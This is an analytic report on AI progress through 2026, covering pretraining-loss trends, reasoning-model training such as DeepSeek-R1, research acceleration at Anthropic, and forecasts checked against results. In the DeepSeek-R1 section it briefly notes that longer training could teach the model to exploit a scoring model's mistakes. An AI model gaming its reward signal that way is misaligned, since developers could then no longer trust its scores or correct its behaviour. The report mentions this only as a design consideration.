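| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | not released | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The losses are low because code is more predictable than prose, but small differences still matter. According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

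Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted the loss against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving the internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

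GPT-4.5 looks less disappointing in this record than it did to many users. Its loss was about 4% lower than GPT-4's. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 compute law predicts an 11% fall for ten times the compute. For the same increase from GPT-4's scale (roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI), the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a fall of only about 1.5%, because most of the remaining loss at that scale is unavoidable. The comparison is rough because nobody fitted either formula to OpenAI's code, but it gives no sign that scaling had suddenly stopped working.

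The competition had changed by the time GPT-4.5 appeared. OpenAI's o1 was already out and scored higher on a broad index of capabilities, 142.5 to GPT-4.5's 137, with a weaker base model and more reinforcement learning.

### Doubts about the measurement

Part of the bend in OpenAI's curve could come from how the company measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises one possible cause, the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss per token rises even when the model is no worse.

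The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens and that OpenAI did not correct for this. GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.9, or about 0.81, on GPT-4's scale, a big improvement on 0.91. In the new tokens, GPT-3.5 would have started at 1.10 instead of 0.99. If the models of late 2025 were still at about 0.90, the loss would have fallen by nearly 0.07 a year before the break, and the speed-up would shrink from sevenfold to between two- and threefold. OpenAI may well have made the correction, but the sevenfold estimate depends heavily on how little the loss fell in the earlier years.

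The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code. A model with more code in its training mix will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that the shape is an artefact.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against the objection about code. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and Ivanov's conclusions hardly changed with the choice of text. But the 19 don't include the OpenAI models in dispute, so a shift towards code at OpenAI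 could still explain part of its fall.

### A new acceleration or a late catch-up

If the bend is real, the most obvious explanation is that pretraining research sped up in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary one. gw says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research together, and used compute that it could have used earlier. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large run, since outsiders think such runs usually take three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises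 METR for leaving it out.

We can roughly check whether a catch-up would be big enough. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by about 0.034, and Karpathy estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141. Compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a company that kept its compute flat for two years would need a 25-fold increase to catch up.

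| What OpenAI caught up on | Increase in effective compute | Expected fall in loss | Share of the actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of compute growth | 25-fold | 0.048 | 34% |
| The same, plus software progress of threefold a year | 225-fold | 0.080 | 57% |
| The same, plus software progress of tenfold a year | 2,500-fold | 0.116 | 82% |

Compute alone falls well short, but compute and two years of better methods together come fairly close if methods improved as fast as Anson Ho's best guess. The first step is the weak point, because its figure of 0.034 rests on one pair of models, a rounded loss for GPT-4 and an outsider's estimate of compute. If OpenAI didn't correct for the new tokenizer, GPT-4.5's true gain was larger and the catch-up explains more. But some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better methods, in which case ten times the compute was worth less than 0.034 and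 the catch-up explains less.

The company's rate of improvement should slow again in 2027 if it was catching up, but not if its research has sped up. The internal model's 0.732 is another clear step down from Astra, but it came too soon after Astra to show which explanation is right.

### Why capability scores did not bend

A much faster fall in the loss ought to show up in what the finished models can do. Yet neither ECI nor METR's own capability index changes slope at the beginning of 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article about a note METR published on 5 December. In the note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that the loss measures only one of two abilities that matter.

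On the benchmarks behind both indices, a model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and some models gain more from this than others. A developer can therefore raise a model's scores without lowering its next-token prediction loss, by training it to make better use of the text it writes. OpenAI did much of this in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 its base models improved instead, so its scores could have kept rising at a steady rate even though the source of the gains changed.

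The timing fits, because OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the loss was almost flat. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, points out that the rate of increase about doubled. OpenAI has also found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which is where one would expect a better base model to help.

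The explanation is still slightly convenient, because it requires one source of progress to have slowed down just as the other sped up. METR published it as a note, a format that gets less review than its reports. A more convincing test would use questions that models must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the explanation is right, the trend in those scores should change slope in early 2026.

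### Anthropic's record

Anthropic replied with its own loss curve on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning.

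| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

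Anthropic and OpenAI used different test text, so we can compare only the shapes of their loss curves, and Anthropic's bends less. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The speed-up is smaller if only released models are counted. The result also depends on the starting point, and the published account lists no values between February 2025 and April 2026. METR likewise concluded that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

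This somewhat supports gw's explanation. If a breakthrough in pretraining had reached the whole industry in early 2026, both companies' curves should have bent sharply. If OpenAI had instead fixed an internal problem, only its curve would have bent. The same difference could also appear if OpenAI made a breakthrough that Anthropic missed.

### Whether there was a limit

Pretraining loss has kept falling since 2024, by about a sixth at OpenAI and by 15% among Anthropic's released models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining had been improving all along but was less exciting than the work on reasoning.

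That is a little generous to OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the same chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and sees improvement resume only with GPT-5.3. Unless the tokenizer masks a large gain, the reporters of 2024 had noticed a real slowdown in OpenAI's pretraining. But they and Sutskever were wrong to treat it as a general limit, because Anthropic's loss fell by 5% between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that same year.

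GPT-4.5 suggests that the most likely obstacle was cost. OpenAI had this better base model in February 2025, but its main models had higher losses for the rest of that year, and GPT-5.5, in 2026, only matched it. GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and OpenAI got more capability from reinforcement learning on a cheaper base. A company that can improve its product more cheaply another way has good reason to stop enlarging its base model for a while, even if a larger one would be better.

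Pretraining also kept contributing outside these two companies. Among Ivanov's 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year for models with the same base loss, while the best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year. So roughly half of the progress was associated with better base models, though the share that did not depend on base loss could be anywhere from 35% to 75%.

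Sutskever's reason for expecting a limit, the shortage of text, remains untested because neither company publishes the number of tokens it uses. For their 2026 models, the companies may have overcome a real shortage by using synthetic text and training on the same text more than once, or the shortage may not yet have begun to matter.

### Smaller training runs and more research compute

Anthropic's release showed that its models had used surprisingly little compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. These figures include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

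A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3's training did. Epoch AI estimates that compute has increased 10,000-fold since 2020. Counting from GPT-3, that would put the leading models at around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 30 times more than a 10²⁶ run. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models and lowered his guess after the announcement.

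If outsiders have made the same mistake about other companies, compute has grown by less than fivefold a year, and earlier estimates that it accounts for about half of recent progress are too high. There is no way to check this yet. McCandlish doesn't know the other companies' figures and believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, so Claude may be an exception.

The word "most" also means that the strongest models could be exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and suspects that Anthropic trained one of the Opus models partly on the output of Mythos. If so, the compute used to train Mythos would normally be left out of that Opus model's total, as with DistilBERT and the larger model it was trained from.

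Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of algorithmic progress. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, but also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Both can be true, because a training run uses only part of a company's compute. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, most of which fail, and even a good idea needs trials at several sizes before it goes into a large run. Companies also use compute to generate synthetic text. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work, and only a small part on the final training runs of the models it released.

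Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tadepalli uses a formula in which ten times the compute for experiments, with the same researchers, makes software improve 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. Ten times the labour, human or AI, with the same compute, makes it improve 3.5 times as fast. METR estimates that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. But when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI itself. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main result does not depend on this particular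 formula.

A standard tally includes only the final training run, so it counts none of this as compute. If a company uses 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments and finds a way to train its next model with a third of the compute, the tally records a threefold gain from better methods. So Kaplan could be right that algorithms have dominated even if compute played a much larger role than the size of Claude's training runs suggests.

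### What the companies leave out

The records list a loss and a date for each model. Dividing the credit among compute, data and the transformer would also require each model's training compute, parameter count, and the amount and type of text it learned from. McCandlish says companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic's upper limit for "most" models is too imprecise for a calculation.

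From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, for example, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 exponent this would take

(0.279 / 0.237)^(1/0.05) ≈ 26

times as much effective compute. Anthropic could have got there with 26 times the compute and no better methods, with the same compute and methods 26 times as efficient, or with about a fivefold gain in each. All three give the same loss. The 26 is also uncertain, because the exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, and a formula with a floor would give a higher number.

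Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Readers who assumed an exponent could then estimate how much of the fall came from larger runs, but they still couldn't separate the effect of better text from that of better architectures. To do that, a company would have to repeat Patel and Han's experiment with models tens of thousands of times more expensive than theirs.

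## Reasoning models: gains from reinforcement learning

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, but the finished models improved greatly. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128 points and o3 147 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain about two and a half times as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. o3 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make this reasoning more effective.

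OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December, but published little about how it trained either. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with a much fuller account of its training.

### Learning from answers a program can check

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. Each round of training had four steps:

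1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with some reasoning followed by a final result.
2. A program checks the results. In mathematics it compares them with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. Correct results earn a reward, and so does using the required format. The content of the reasoning earns nothing.
3. The program compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

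A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive A more likely and those of answers with a negative A less likely.

Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format, and 4 are correct. Correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its A rises to 3.87, so a correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare.

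If all 16 answers are wrong, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a good pretrained model. A model with a 15% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 93% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for a model with a 0.1% chance.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The base model was the same throughout, so neither a new architecture nor a larger pretraining corpus can explain the difference.

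R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained the final R1 on a few thousand readable worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning for reasoning. Comparing R1's scores before and after reinforcement learning is a stricter test of what it added, because the model had already learned to lay out its reasoning.

| Test | Before | After |
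|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests, judged by GPT-4) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Training on the few thousand examples had already raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, which suggests that much of the ability was present in the base model and needed only a little training to bring it out. Guo and colleagues make the same point. DeepSeek's pretraining corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The fall on ArenaHard shows the limits of the method, which had no reliable way to reward good answers to open-ended requests. When DeepSeek later used a model to score such answers, it did so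 only for the last 400 training steps, because longer training could teach R1 to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

### Why longer reasoning helps

A transformer with N parameters does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, about 2N operations. If it has to answer immediately, a hard problem gets no more calculation than an easy one, and all the calculation has to fit into one pass through the layers. Written reasoning removes this limit because the model can work out an intermediate result, write it down, and use attention to read it back in later passes. It can also check a step and try another approach.

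R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not instruct it to write more. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped.

The drawback is that longer answers take more compute to generate. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 training examples for R1, and the mathematical ones averaged about 6,100 tokens. A model that replied in 300 tokens would need about a twentieth of the compute.

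### A tenfold gain for little training compute

The 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each. Had every answer reached the maximum length, they would have totalled about 211 billion tokens. Writing a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes 6N, so the upper limit is

8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.11 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

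or about 2% of the pretraining compute. This leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which are expensive in long answers, but most answers were far below the maximum length. The share of the cost was probably higher than the share of the operations, because chips work inefficiently when they generate one token at a time.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Using the known relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores, they found a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME. In their subtitle, they call this as big an improvement as the transformer "at least on some benchmarks". In an earlier statistical study, Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at 7 to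 10, though they measured loss rather than test scores. The three benchmarks used for o1 have answers that are easy to check, so the figure is weak evidence of gains in writing or judgement.

The tenfold figure also covers only training compute. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so it needs about 3.2 times as much compute to produce each token. A reasoning model that writes 20 times as many tokens needs 20 times as much compute per answer. Developers therefore saved a large amount of pretraining compute, but the extra compute needed for each answer offset part of that saving.

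### A faster trend or one jump at each company

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, sped up by 40% from October 2024.

The timing doesn't perfectly match the release of reasoning models, because April 2024 is five months before o1's preview. By Epoch AI's scores, non-reasoning models had already raised the record from 127 points in April to 132 in May. In September, o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside the preview, raised it to 136. The largest single increase of 2024, from 136 to 142, came with the full o1 in December.

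A more detailed analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of them, which lean heavily on mathematics and programming, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code without any tools, a situation that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

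The same record could also mean that each company sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning models, and that these jumps look like a faster trend only because they came at different times. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test of this. The "before" rates below start with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the "after" rates end with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

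| Company | ECI points a year before | Jump | ECI points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 12.5 (GPT-4o to o1, December 2024) | 9.9 |
| Anthropic | 11.6 | 7.5 (Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 11.1 |
| Google | 19.2 | 8.7 (Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 Pro, spring 2025) | 16.3 |

Anthropic's and Google's results fit a single jump quite well, while OpenAI also improved faster afterwards. I would not rely on the exact rates, because the interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 115 to 133. Anthropic and Google were also catching up with OpenAI in the earlier period, which makes their pace then look fast.

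### Compute and data in a new form

Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to use compute. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. At that ratio, two tenfold increases in post-training compute would bring it level with pretraining.

OpenAI made one such increase between o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* The essay argued that at this pace, the compute used for reinforcement learning would catch up with the largest training budgets within perhaps a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for total training compute, and progress might slow too.

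Matheus Popst makes a related objection in a forum comment, arguing that the recent acceleration may be temporary because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. Popst adds that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with their code, so AI coding help cannot have caused the first acceleration.

Reinforcement learning also needs a different kind of data from pretraining, namely hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers. Web pages rarely supply both, so companies buy tasks and training environments from specialist suppliers. These environments are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository where a program can test whether the model has done the job. The amount of text can be small, as with R1, whose roughly 800,000 training examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining corpus. For the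 reasoning examples, DeepSeek had a model write several answers to each question and kept only correct ones.

Slow checking can also limit reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took too long to run, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence of a second acceleration emerged in 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so this acceleration is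 separate from the one in 2024.

Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate.

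METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

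If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace while compute grows at its old rate. And if research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, tripling its pace through labour alone takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

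Tadepalli, as described earlier, credits part of the acceleration to the extra compute that more productive researchers need for their experiments. If labour and research compute both grow K-fold, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

so labour gets 55% of the credit and research compute 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% of the whole acceleration and research compute 36%, with 20% left for other causes. Research compute therefore explains more than a third of the acceleration on this account, but not most of it.

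The calculation assumes that extra compute costs the same however much the company already uses. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, reports that Tadepalli considers this assumption probably false. If the cost rises steeply, the company buys less compute and AI's share of the credit is larger, but that share would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

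Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But that includes the cost of serving customers. Steady growth in research compute would only sustain the old pace of progress, so research compute must have grown faster than before to explain an acceleration, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

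METR and Tadepalli may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then neither gain would have happened without AI, and AI deserves credit for both. Tadepalli instead divides the credit among the inputs to the research. Because compute and methods are also joint causes of progress, any split between them is partly a convention too.

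Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that progress doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless on its own. This doesn't rule out that a shortage of compute will limit the acceleration later.

### What explanations based on 2019 to 2023 miss

Accounts of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could leave out reinforcement learning and lose little accuracy, since it took a tiny share of training compute in those years. Such accounts explain R1-Zero badly, because its reinforcement learning stage added only 2% to the compute but raised a mathematics score fivefold. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law predicts almost no improvement from that much extra compute, with the loss falling by only 0.1%. The architecture cannot explain the gain either, because it stayed the same.

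Reasoning models still depend on pretraining and the transformer. Reinforcement learning worked on DeepSeek-V3-Base because pretraining had produced a model that sometimes found the right answer, and long reasoning depends on attention to use what the model has already written. But since 2024, an account of progress that covers only training compute, pretraining text and architecture has left out several large factors: the compute and tasks used in reinforcement learning, the tokens a model writes before it answers, and the experiments behind each new method. Such an account may be less outdated for work that no program can check, where there is much less evidence that progress has accelerated.

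## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Anyone who predicted AI progress from pretraining alone would have missed the gains from reasoning models. To compare expectations with results, we need forecasts that gave both a number and a date. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021, and most of the forecasts of AI's abilities were too low.

### A contest on mathematics and exam questions

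In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system had scored 6.9% at the time.

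| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90% probability. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

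The size of the MATH error depends heavily on the deadline, however. The 50.3% score came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day the contest closed. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Google made Minerva by training PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3, on a further 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and its developers had it answer each problem many times and took the most common answer. In 2021 the only published results on the MATH benchmark came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without these techniques, so forecasters had little evidence of what better methods and more suitable training text could do.

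In July 2022 Steinhardt made personal forecasts for June 2023 and published the reasoning behind them. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Steinhardt then estimated the sources of the latest 18-point gain on MATH in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

| Source of the gain on MATH | Expected in 2022, points | Estimated afterwards, points |
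|---|---|---|
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| More pretraining text | overlooked | 2 |
| Better written reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Further training on mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| A better way to choose among answers | 8, perhaps 25 | 0 |

The right-hand column is an informed guess, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training text. It suggests that Steinhardt got the total roughly right partly because his errors cancelled out. Larger models and more text contributed more than he expected, while extra mathematical training made a negative contribution, because the new system used only 1.5 billion tokens of it. A better way to choose among answers did exist and raised the score by about 10 points, but its developers had trained it on data that the contest's rules excluded.

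### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Among other questions, they were asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters also did worse than the experts on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Across all four questions, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared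 with 24.6% from the experts.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so their low forecasts for AI were not simply the result of general caution. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

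### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute has since run regular surveys of a larger panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies.

| Question | Experts' median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
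| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 60% by 2040 | Two problems in autumn 2026 |

The FrontierMath result comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The programming forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That result is less reliable than it looks, because the test set had only 15 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The task-length forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their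 AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026. Even with a baseline of 1.5 hours from that April, the experts expected task length to increase over the rest of the year by little more than it did within weeks with one new model.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved by 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-readable mathematics long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

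Just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. But when someone asked Claude how likely a proof was in the following 40 days, it gave a probability of 0.05%.

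Some of the panel's forecasts were low because of prize rules rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report explains that at least two years must pass between publication and an award, so many sceptics called the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. Other sceptics argued that language models lacked the creativity for such problems and that AI would need entirely new architectures.

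Todd found one prominent person who had expected AI to solve major open problems so soon. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, made that forecast in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### A survey that got most benchmarks right

The website AI Digest ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people predicted events in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

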